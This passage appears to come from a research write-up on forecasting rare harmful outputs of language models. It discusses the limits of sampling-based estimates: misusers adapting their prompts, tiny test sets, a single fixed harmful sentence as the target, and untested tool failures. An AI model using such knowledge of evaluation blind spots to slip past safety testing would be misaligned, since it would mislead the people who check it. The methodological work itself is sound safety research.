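The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model receives in use. People who try to misuse a model adapt their requests to it, and the experiments did not cover this. The largest comparisons covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions of requests a popular model receives. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a specific recipe for chlorine gas, but a model could give the same information in many other ways. Each forecast uses only ten prompts, so it depends heavily on which prompts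 were sampled.

For the same reason, removing odd prompts can make the forecast badly wrong. An evaluator who removes the oddest 1% of a 1,000-prompt sample deletes ten prompts, and those could be the ten that determine the result.

An evaluator can also oversample conversations that are likelier to lead to misbehaviour, then adjust for their higher chance of selection, as in active testing. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their simulation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods for estimating rare events, some for finding rare prompts and others for finding rare replies to the same prompt. But if a new model can use tools that the old one lacked, the old conversations won't contain the situations in which those tools go wrong, however they are weighted, so someone has to write those test items by hand.
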